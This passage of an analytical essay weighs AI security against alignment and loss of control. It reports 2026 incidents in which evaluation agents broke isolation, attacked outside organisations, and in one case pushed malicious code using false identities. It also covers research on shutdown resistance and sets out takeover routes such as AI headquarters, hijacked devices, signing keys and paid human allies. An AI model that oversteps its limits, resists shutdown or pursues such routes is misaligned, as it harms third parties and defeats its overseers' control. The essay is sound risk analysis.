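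The organisation that an agent has broken into has much less information. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the victim sees only an intrusion. The victim may not keep its logs long enough to learn more. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and companies commonly keep logs for 90 days.

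The objection is strongest during the emergency. The operator has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials whatever the cause, without waiting to classify it. The cause matters when the operator decides what to repair. An attacker who used a prompt injection may try again with a different page. If the agent acted without instruction, there may be no attacker to find, but other copies of the same model might do the same thing in the same situation.

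### The comparison with a human insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive posts as insiders, as it does people. They define an insider as a person or system with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models already have such access. Some run on the US military's classified networks, and the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users.

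The evidence for the second feature comes mostly from laboratory tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked information, used blackmail, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that behaviour in contrived, adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment, but still call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose.

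The comparison with insider risk is useful when motives are unknown. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had legitimate control of the city's network and shut others out of parts of it. Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba. In the agencies' terms, Childs would resemble a control incident and Montes would be closer to a prompt injection, since a foreign government was directing her. A programme against insider risk covers both cases, because access limits and account monitoring can be applied without knowing the motive in advance.

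"Functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, though. Employers rely on interviews, background checks and the threat of prosecution because people take bribes, hold grudges and fear prison. A model has no finances or foreign relatives to investigate, but its developer can put it in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with an analyst. Every copy of a model also shares whatever tendencies its training produced, so misbehavior by one copy is stronger evidence about the others than one engineer's disloyalty is about their colleagues.

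Pistillo and colleagues also note that most existing insider policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes meant to detect insiders like Montes may not cover a model with the same access.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to have no internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had exploited several weaknesses, one of them previously unknown, while aggressively pursuing the test's objective.

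In a separate investigation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Lebanon24, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that they were trying to get solutions to problems they couldn't solve. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because METR carried out the investigation itself. In both accounts, the agents were trying to succeed at the test rather than to escape human control for its own sake. The breach fits the agencies'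 definition well because the operator had set a clear limit, the agents broke it on a large scale, and no attacker had told them to.

Anthropic's cases fit this category less neatly. The Space Lab reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. TechRadar reports that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that one model released a malicious software package, which ran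 on 15 systems.

If the models took the statement about the simulation at face value, they were following instructions to break into computers and had no reason to think that any of the computers belonged to strangers. Whether that counts as "uninstructed" depends on how one describes the instruction. Anthropic told the models to attack what they found in a simulation, and they found real systems, but it never told them to attack those three organisations. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around the models. That seems fair for this part of the record, though a careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company would probably have stopped to ask.

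The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested agents under different conditions. In July 2026, it gave them a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately left the internet open and switched off some of the model providers' safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities. Eurasia Review reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

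AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 is roughly one in 47,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because all of AISI's agents had a way out and probably few of Anthropic's did. Anthropic's low figure may mostly reflect how rarely its machines were online. Neither figure is a failure rate for the products customers use. Anthropic's count is also uncertain, because Lebanon24 mentions six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at a laboratory it doesn't name, which looks like the same review counted differently.

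The public record probably omits many incidents. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, who counts more than 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, and its executive doesn't explain the higher figure. But the delays listed in the article suggest that companies were slow to find these incidents. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and Anthropic said it took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

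### Resistance to being switched off

Agents can also break an operator's limits by interfering with a shutdown. In February 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog. In some trials, both on the physical robot and in simulation, the model acted to prevent its shutdown. A framework from the Transformative Futures Institute (2026) cites research on shutdown resistance, scheming and deception as a reason to treat loss of control as a near-term concern.

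Sceptics reply that ambiguous instructions explain this kind of behaviour. A model told to finish a task faces a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, and nobody has told it which takes priority. It may put the task first simply because that is what it was instructed to do. On this reading, the behaviour results from a badly written instruction and is not evidence of anything like a wish to survive.

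Researchers can test whether ambiguous instructions explain a model's resistance to shutdown by adding a sentence saying that shutdown always comes first. If the resistance disappears, ambiguity was probably the explanation. If some of it remains, ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, although the model might still be following its instructions unreliably without having a settled tendency to resist.

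Even if the sceptics are right, the operator still has a problem. Russell and colleagues' argument about switching machines off doesn't depend on a wish to survive, and the reason they describe for resisting shutdown remains when an instruction mentions only the task. The pharmacy would have to remember to state that shutdown takes priority every time it wrote new instructions for its robot. It would do better to give the planner no means of interfering with the stop command, for example by wiring the command straight to the motor controller, because a model can resist a shutdown only if it can affect some part of the process.

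### Does security explain these breaches?

People who see a shared cause can point out that each breach depended on an opening. If OpenAI's isolation had held, its agents would have had no path to Hugging Face. If Anthropic's test machines had been disconnected from the internet, the models would have attacked only practice computers, as intended. Mirai relied on a similar kind of opening, factory passwords. Security engineers know how to look for such faults without any theory of what an AI system will try to do.

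An opening doesn't produce a breach until someone or something tries to use it. Mirai's creators wrote a program to try the passwords, but nobody wrote one to attack Hugging Face. That attempt came from the agents' training and the goal of the test, and Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed it to training that had rewarded such behaviour. The failure of the isolation explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack on another company while the other 500 or so did not.

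The shared-cause claim is therefore right about the openings and mostly wrong about the attempts. The breach of Hugging Face needed both an opening and an attempt, so it is not very useful to ask which was the real cause. How far people intended the attempts also varied, but all three sets of tests were about cybersecurity, so people had already asked the agents to attack something. The record is therefore much better evidence that agents will exceed the limits of a hacking task than that they will start hacking unprompted.

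Not every opening is a security fault, either. AISI left internet access open on purpose. The agent with the false identities tried to get past a person's judgement but failed. The model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police needed only a way to send a message. As operators let agents write emails, make payments and move machinery, more of the harm that agents could do will come through channels that are working correctly rather than through security faults.

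Capability also affects which flaws an agent can use to escape. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw, so no routine check for known flaws would have found it. A weaker agent might not have escaped the same isolation. The agencies evidently expect agents to keep finding such openings, since they advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

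Poor security may even help produce the attempts. An agent in training becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. If the training environment has a hole in it, such as a careless network setting, and agents that go through the hole score better, training will strengthen the habit of looking for holes. The OpenAI researchers' explanation is consistent with this, though Lebanon24 reports it third-hand. The agencies appear to share the worry, because they advise that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

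This would be a more direct causal link between device security and misalignment than the openings are, but only for systems that learn in the environment where the fault is. The cameras that Mirai hijacked did not learn from the attack, and changing their passwords was enough to keep the next intruder out. If an agent has learned to look for security holes, closing the one it used will block that route, but the agent may keep looking for others wherever it works next.

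## Losing control without any breach

Each breach in the summer of 2026 required an opening and an attempt to use it. The pharmacy lost the ability to run deliveries without its software, though there had been neither an opening nor an attempt to use one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole economies and states could lose control in this way, through ordinary decisions to let AI systems do more of the work. This forecast is contested, but the case for separability depends on only a small part of it. If even one organisation can lose control of a system that nobody has hacked and that breaks no rule, then some losses of control are not security failures.

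### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations hand decisions to software because it decides faster or more cheaply than their staff.
2. Competition penalises organisations that keep people in charge.
3. People who stop doing the work lose the skill, and their employers stop paying for the means to do it by hand.
4. Someone with the right to approve each handover approves it.
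5. An organisation can therefore end up unable to direct or replace its software, although nobody has ever gained unauthorised access to it.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect this delegation. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly than their rivals and might eventually go out of business. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants may be the first to outcompete a purely human workforce. A person still signs such a team's work, but the work may not reflect the values that people working alone would have brought to it.

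Skills can start to decline before the software works well. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects software to take over a job within ten years has little reason to train for it, and an employer that expects the same has little reason to offer the training. A few years later, the employer can't find trained staff, so it needs the software.

This differs from a hijacking because the people who make each decision are entitled to make it. A board votes for the purchase, a manager widens the software's permissions, and the personnel department doesn't replace an engineer who retires. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader permissions in higher-stakes settings, but a permission that a manager grants under pressure is still valid.

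Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader claim about society, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and paying customers. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, people could still vote and shop, but they would have much less leverage. They could lose this leverage even if each AI system correctly followed its own instructions. People also couldn't count on one institution to correct another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

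### A control room that hands over dispatch

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Dispatch means setting how much power stations and batteries produce or absorb. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), it still relies mainly on human operators in control centres. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose five arrangements for using AI agents in dispatch, which differ in where the human check falls. Suppose a national operator with 300 generating units and batteries, and three engineers on each shift, adopts them one after another. The arrangements and the rough time scales come from Zhang and colleagues, while the staffing and the last column are illustrative.

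| Arrangement | Who may override | How long an override takes | Could staff run dispatch by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: the software watches the grid and reports | Engineers make every decision, so there is nothing to override | No time | Yes, they do it on every shift |
| Advice: it drafts the next day's plan | The duty engineer, who accepts or rejects each plan | Hours, before the plan takes effect | Yes, though they write fewer plans from scratch |
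| Approval: it prepares a new dispatch every 15 minutes | The duty engineer, at set checkpoints | Minutes | For some of the units, or with extra staff |
| Limits: it dispatches by itself within limits that engineers set | The shift supervisor, who can tighten the limits or switch it off | Seconds to switch it off, hours to call in enough people to replace it | Only if enough people have stayed in practice |
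| Contracts: it also buys capacity from battery owners | Managers, who can stop new purchases but can't withdraw signed ones | Until the contracts run out | No, because nobody on shift knows all the commitments |

Once the software works within limits, the number of staff matters as much as their skill. In Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries*, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde says a British control-room engineer takes about 40 seconds to send one instruction by hand. That doesn't include deciding which unit to use. At that rate, one engineer could instruct 22 units in a 15-minute cycle, and the three on shift could instruct 66. If all 300 units needed new instructions, the operator would need 14 engineers just to send them. The supervisor would still be allowed to switch the software off, but the three engineers couldn't send all the instructions in time.

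Zhang and colleagues would go no further than approval for this kind of dispatch, because people still have minutes to react and can partly correct an error in the next cycle. But they also explain why an operator would move beyond advice: an engineer can't keep up with digesting every proposal and acting on it within 15 minutes. They warn that when an agent runs for long periods without trouble, its supervisors become less able to take over, and this decline doesn't appear in the agent's own performance figures. CIGRE, an international body of grid engineers, also warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. Both warnings are plausible, but skill loss is the least well-supported premise in the grid example, because Zhang and colleagues offer no measurements from working control rooms and the few prototypes they cite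 have run only on simulators.

They also describe two ways an agent could go beyond what anyone approved. If no dispatch satisfies all the limits, an agent might relax one of them to find a solution. The result would then pass a safety check that uses the relaxed limits. An agent that remembers what worked might also develop operating habits that no engineer has reviewed. In these cases, nobody approved some of the steps, though there is still no intruder. The argument applies most clearly to software that stays strictly within its permissions.

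Actual grid operators are mostly near the top of the table. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give the Texas grid's operators recommendations in real time. Britain has gone somewhat further, and its record shows why people want the handover. The control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, "skips" a unit when it pays more for another unit to do the same job, according to NESO's *Skip rates*. Network limits make some skips unavoidable, but NESO has put the cost of one main category at £2.9 million a month. Battery owners complained in an open letter in 2024, and NESO promised an updated dispatch algorithm, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP*. Engineers also gained a platform for instructing many batteries at once, and it was soon handling about half of the batteries' dispatch volume, as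 Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* reports.

The average skip rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% a year later, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). NESO credits better control-room tools for the drop. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* reports that NESO also planned to have engineers set limits and an optimiser work within them from April 2026. This plan partly resembles the "limits" arrangement.

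This record fits the argument only partly. NESO has no rival operator that could take its customers, so the pressure came from costs and from battery owners who were losing sales. Engineers also still work in the control room. NESO's plans for 2025 included a battery dispatch engineer on duty around the clock, and *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* describes the platform as support for engineers' decisions. Britain is good evidence that operators delegate for sensible reasons, but it doesn't show that their staff have lost the ability to take over.

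### Can people take control back?

One could object that the owners can revoke the software's authority whenever they like. The supervisor can switch it off, the board can cancel the contract, and parliament can ban it. No outsider controls the software, and as described, it does nothing to resist.

But a right to override the software means little if the supervisor cannot use it. If switching the software off would mean blackouts by the evening, she will do it only when the software is about to cause something worse than blackouts. She will put up with anything less serious, such as a dispatch pattern that slowly wears out the power stations or favours one region over another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for civilisation as a whole, where people could keep formal authority after losing any effective influence.

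But depending on a system is different from losing control to it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A hospital can't run without electricity, but the electricity company doesn't choose which patients the hospital treats. People can also rebuild lost abilities. If the operator needed six months to retrain its engineers, it would spend those six months without a dependable way to halt the software safely. That arguably meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control, but it would meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition only if the retraining were extremely costly. The fallback could also be another program. An operator that keeps its older, simpler dispatch program in working order can switch off the new one without needing 14 engineers.

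History gives the objectors more support. Institutions have adopted a great deal of automation without losing control of it. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to choose the calculation, and AI systems increasingly do that too. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a break with the past, but it is still a forecast.

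Grids have particularly strong institutions. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that reliability standards already require operators to keep the system stable through defined kinds of failure, and that monitoring and fallback are part of the design. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) adds that grids must comply with the EU's AI Act, which it takes to require human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule the more it costs them. A company could also technically comply with an oversight rule by employing an engineer who approves every dispatch without reading it, in which case the control room would formally still be at approval while the software dispatched by itself.

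Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but neglect the resistance that would slow it down, such as strikes, new laws and changes in public opinion. Textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, though he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects delegation to be uneven, since Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. On unevenness, Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't. But that assumes the countries that delegate most will prosper, and a country whose grid failed because nobody could run it would give others a reason not to delegate.

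Jedlička's objection seriously weakens the forecast that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but it weakens the case for separability much less. If Germany kept its engineers in practice and one American utility didn't, the utility would still have lost control without a breach.

### Slow damage that ends in an attack

Security is relevant again in another account of gradual loss. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the second type, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require such an event, because people could lose their influence while everything kept working.

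Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Persuasive fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Insecure household devices have joined botnets that attack power grids and communication networks. The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

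Device security therefore appears twice in this story, as part of the slow damage and in the final attack. This makes it hard to use accumulative risk as a pure case of losing control without a breach. But the story does show how the two problems can make each other worse. If an attack takes out the dispatch software, an operator whose engineers can take over has an expensive night, but one whose engineers can't could face weeks of blackouts. The operator's decisions to let those skills lapse were all authorised, and they determine how much damage the attack does.

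The scenario shows that such a sequence is conceivable, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability. Critics might object that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or being permanently crippled. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that it would be irreversible, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Jedlička's complaint about missing feedback applies here too, although Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process allows for partial recoveries.

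### Secure with the wrong goal, or well aligned with no security

There is also a simpler argument for separability that doesn't depend on any forecast. To show that neither security nor alignment implies the other, it is enough to give one possible example of a system that is secure but not aligned and one of a system that is aligned but not secure.

Suppose the grid operator's security is perfect, so no outsider can send a command, alter the software or read its data. The operator wants cheap, reliable power, but it trains the software to achieve the lowest possible skip rate. NESO says its own measure of the skip rate leaves out units that have to run for 31 minutes or more once they start. Suppose this operator uses the same measure. The software can then pass over a cheap power station that needs an hour's run without raising the skip rate, and it does so whenever another choice is more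 convenient. The skip rate improves while customers' bills go up. Every instruction is genuine and within the software's permissions, so a firm hired to break in would find no security flaw to report.

Defences against attacks from "within", which Russell and colleagues wanted, could keep an operator's own software inside its limits. They would not have helped here, because the software never exceeded its limits. It was allowed to choose between power stations, and any useful permission of that kind also allows bad choices.

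For the opposite case, suppose the software pursues exactly what the operator wants, but the control room's command channel still has its factory password. A stranger logs in and orders 50 power stations to shut down. Good alignment might help a little, because software that understood its operator's aims could question the order, but it can't help if the stranger sends the orders straight to the power stations. A more ambitious intruder could replace the model, and the system would no longer be aligned. Alignment may therefore not last long without security, although the software was well aligned until the intruder replaced it.

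The two properties are logically independent, but they can still affect each other in practice. For example, holes in a training environment could teach an agent to look for more. A developer who is careless about one property may also be careless about the other.

An operator could have both properties and still lose control. Stix and colleagues expect that malfunctions would occasionally occur even if researchers solved alignment. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system, including its staff and management. They point out that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. In the control room, the software is secure and pursues the operator's goals, but the engineers who could do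 its job have retired. If it fails one winter evening, the three people on shift will have to instruct up to 300 units, at 40 seconds each.

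## Would insecure devices help an advanced AI take power?

The grid operator could lose control of its dispatch software even though nothing was working against its engineers. A misaligned AI that did work against the people in charge would need the means to do so. If it got them by taking over insecure servers, robots and substations, it would cause harm by the same route as an ordinary hijacker.

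This shared-route argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system working against human control needs means to act in the world.
2. Networked machines and infrastructure can provide those means.
3. Many of those machines are insecure, so the system could take them over.
4. Securing them therefore lowers the risk of losing control.

The conclusion follows only if the system also lacks other, equally good ways to get what it needs. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise.

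Device security bears mainly on whether an AI system's attempt to take power would succeed. The argument doesn't explain why a system would work against people, which Carlsmith (2022) treats as a separate question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out his premises, which include that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power and that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.

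### What the system would need, and what devices can supply

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The figures depend on guesses about technology in 2036, so they are more an illustration than a forecast.

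People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories without people shutting them down. They might recruit human allies to rent one, or pretend to do ordinary work on a company's servers while using them for something else. If they already operated military drones, they might use them to defend territory. They might also work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

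Carlsmith similarly lists computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour and social influence as useful to an AI seeking power, with hacking as a way to get several of them. He stresses that such an AI would still find it hard to gain power on a large scale. Both accounts support the premise that even a very capable system would need outside resources, but they give insecure household devices little or no role in supplying them.

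An AI system would run poorly on household devices. A large model normally runs on specialised chips with very fast links between them. Splitting one across thousands of hijacked cameras would mean sending intermediate results over slower home internet connections for every word it produced.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) are less dismissive in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, which discusses AI agents that armed forces might build to attack networks without supervision. They concede that delays and limited bandwidth would slow a model running on distant machines, but think a well-resourced state could overcome this within a few years. They expect a careful agent to install itself fully only where it found spare computing power, such as an idle cluster of AI chips, and to leave much smaller programs elsewhere. A hijacked television might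 then be useful as a hiding place or a relay, and defenders would have to find every one of these programs to be sure the agent was gone.

Robots and drones can injure people, but each needs fuel or electricity, maintenance and sometimes ammunition. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, because its supplies limit the damage it can do. The pharmacy's robot, for example, would be harmless by evening if nobody charged it. Software can copy itself without any of these supplies, so Dubber and Lazar worry more about networks than about killer robots.

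Power grids and water systems matter more, though mostly as targets. An AI that shut down a region's grid would gain no money or factories, and it might cut the power to its own servers. It could still benefit from threatening a shutdown.

As people automate more of the economy, it will become more plausible that hijacked machines could help an AI take power. Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories especially important, because a system that controlled them could build other things. Someone who hijacked a typical car factory today would still need human workers to run it.

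### Means that need no hacking

An AI system could get much of what Karnofsky describes without exploiting a flaw in any device. It could earn money by trading or doing research, and pay people to rent servers. Karnofsky expects the authorities to struggle to detect the danger, because the servers would officially belong to those people. The system could also use persuasion or blackmail. Carlsmith adds that such a system could rely heavily on peaceful means, including selling goods and services that people want.

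People might also choose to give an advanced AI access. As an analogy, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan election campaigns, but they would take power if they had the chance. During a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them, and anyone who refused their help might lose an election or a market to someone who accepted it. Better laboratory locks would do little about that pressure, since people would be letting the chimpanzees out on purpose.

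An AI system that worked inside a robot manufacturer would be in a particularly strong position. If its job included preparing software updates, the company might give it access to the signing key, and every robot would accept the updates it sent. Device security would then protect the AI's control of the robots, because outsiders trying to take them back would have to get past the same protections as any other intruder.

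Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both write about AI risk, have discussed the role of robot armies in an AI takeover. Shulman objected that readers had taken one of Christiano's scenarios to involve no robot armies, although AI systems would end up controlling military power. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the scenario, but replied that people would have lost their chance to prevent the outcome well before the robots attacked. If he is right, security on the robots themselves would come late, and earlier decisions about which systems may command them would matter more.

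These routes still have drawbacks that hacking might avoid. Human allies can change their minds or talk to the police, and a company may notice that its trading system is moving money to strange accounts. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that sees its AI open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. He contrasts this with an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers and might be very difficult to remove.

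### How well AI systems can attack networks

The UK's AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

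In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in factories and power stations. The article also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

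Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes could reflect a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six a rate of about 26% to 88%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their scores suggest. The results do show that models can sometimes carry out these attacks from beginning to end. Until April 2025, no model could complete even AISI's expert-level exercises on single hacking problems, and Mythos Preview now solves 73% of them.

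The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. To use a real power station, an AI would also have to keep control of it while engineers disconnected cables and closed valves by hand. And because the models were assigned the attack, the results measure what they can do but not how often they would try it uninstructed.

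Real networks are not necessarily safer than simulated ones, however, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviews the public evidence and describes a common sceptical argument, which is that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is modestly reassuring about misuse by customers, but it is weak evidence about a system that worked against its own developer, because such a system wouldn't need a customer who wanted an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that today's models pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. It sees their abilities as continuing a long trend, and argues that AI can also help defenders a great deal.

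### Who finds the flaws first

Many connected devices are insecure today, as the factory passwords and shared keys of the past decade have shown. But security that stops today's attackers may not stop a more capable AI system. Carlsmith compares the problem to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. If the contractor became a much better hacker, he might get into the account anyway, and his employer might never know. Carlsmith concludes that any strategy that depends on limiting a system's options needs security that improves as the systems do. He adds that other AI systems, including less capable ones, could help with this.

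Defenders have one clear advantage, which is that a maker can search its own software for flaws before selling it. After the sale, attackers have the advantage because they can usually use a flaw sooner than the maker can fix it on every device, and some devices are never fixed. Suppose both sides find a flaw ten days after a robot goes on sale, and the fix takes another 30 days to reach customers. Attackers can use the flaw for those 30 days, and they would still have 30 days if AI cut both sides' search time to one day. Only getting the fix to customers faster would shorten that period.

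AI could therefore help defenders where software is well maintained and attackers where devices are neglected. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Some protections don't depend on finding flaws before attackers do. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing critical networks into separate parts, so that a break-in at a water plant can't spread to the power supply, and keeping the ability to run such systems by hand. They point out that this advice is old and that operators often neglect it because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences too much.

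### Substitute routes and required steps

The value of securing devices depends on whether an AI system would need insecure machines to take power or would have many other options. Hypothetical figures illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose an AI system could gain power through hijacked machines, persuasion, money, legitimate access or blackmail, and each route has a 0.5 probability of being open, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is then 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.969. Perfectly securing every device in the world would close the first route and lower that chance to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.938, a drop of about three percentage points.

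Suppose that the system has to escape from its developer's computers, seize machinery and then keep it while people try to get it back. If each step has a 0.5 probability of success, the whole attempt has a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. If device security cuts the chance of seizing machinery to 0.1, the overall probability falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025. In this example, imperfect device security removes four-fifths of the risk.

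In the table's third row, the system tries the five routes in random order without knowing which are open, and each failed attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting it shut down permanently. In the last two rows, the system has to escape, obtain means by any of the five routes, and then keep what it has gained.

| Situation | Chance of success at first | What people change | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
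| Any of five routes is enough | 0.969 | Close one route | 0.938 |
| Any of five routes is enough | 0.969 | Close three routes | 0.750 |
| Any of five routes is enough, but failed attempts may end in shutdown | 0.666 | Close one route | 0.577 |
| All three steps are necessary | 0.125 | Cut one step from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Escape, any of five routes, then keeping control | 0.242 | Close one route | 0.234 |
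| Escape, any of five routes, then keeping control | 0.242 | Cut the chance of keeping control from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.048 |

Closing one route reduces the risk about three times more if failed attempts can get the system shut down than if they can't. A secure device is then useful partly because a failed attempt to break into it may expose the system. This only works if someone watches for failed attempts, which owners of household cameras rarely do.

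Closing a route also becomes more valuable as fewer remain. Closing the first of the five lowers the risk by 0.031, but closing the last lowers it by 0.5. Someone could therefore accept that device security does little by itself and still want it in a programme that also deals with money, persuasion and legitimate access.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong. Dung and Mai (2025) write that defence in depth, using several protections in case some fail, depends on how correlated the failures are. They are discussing techniques for aligning AI systems, but the point also applies to routes to power. Suppose three of the five routes depend on the same hacking skill, so that they are open or closed together. The chance that at least one route is open is then 0.875. Securing one of the three against some other weakness does not change that chance, because the skill still opens the other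 two. A measure that defeated the skill would close all three and lower the chance to 0.750.

Required steps can also be correlated. If one skill were enough to complete all three, the system's chance of success would be 0.5 rather than 0.125, and three layers would protect no better than one.

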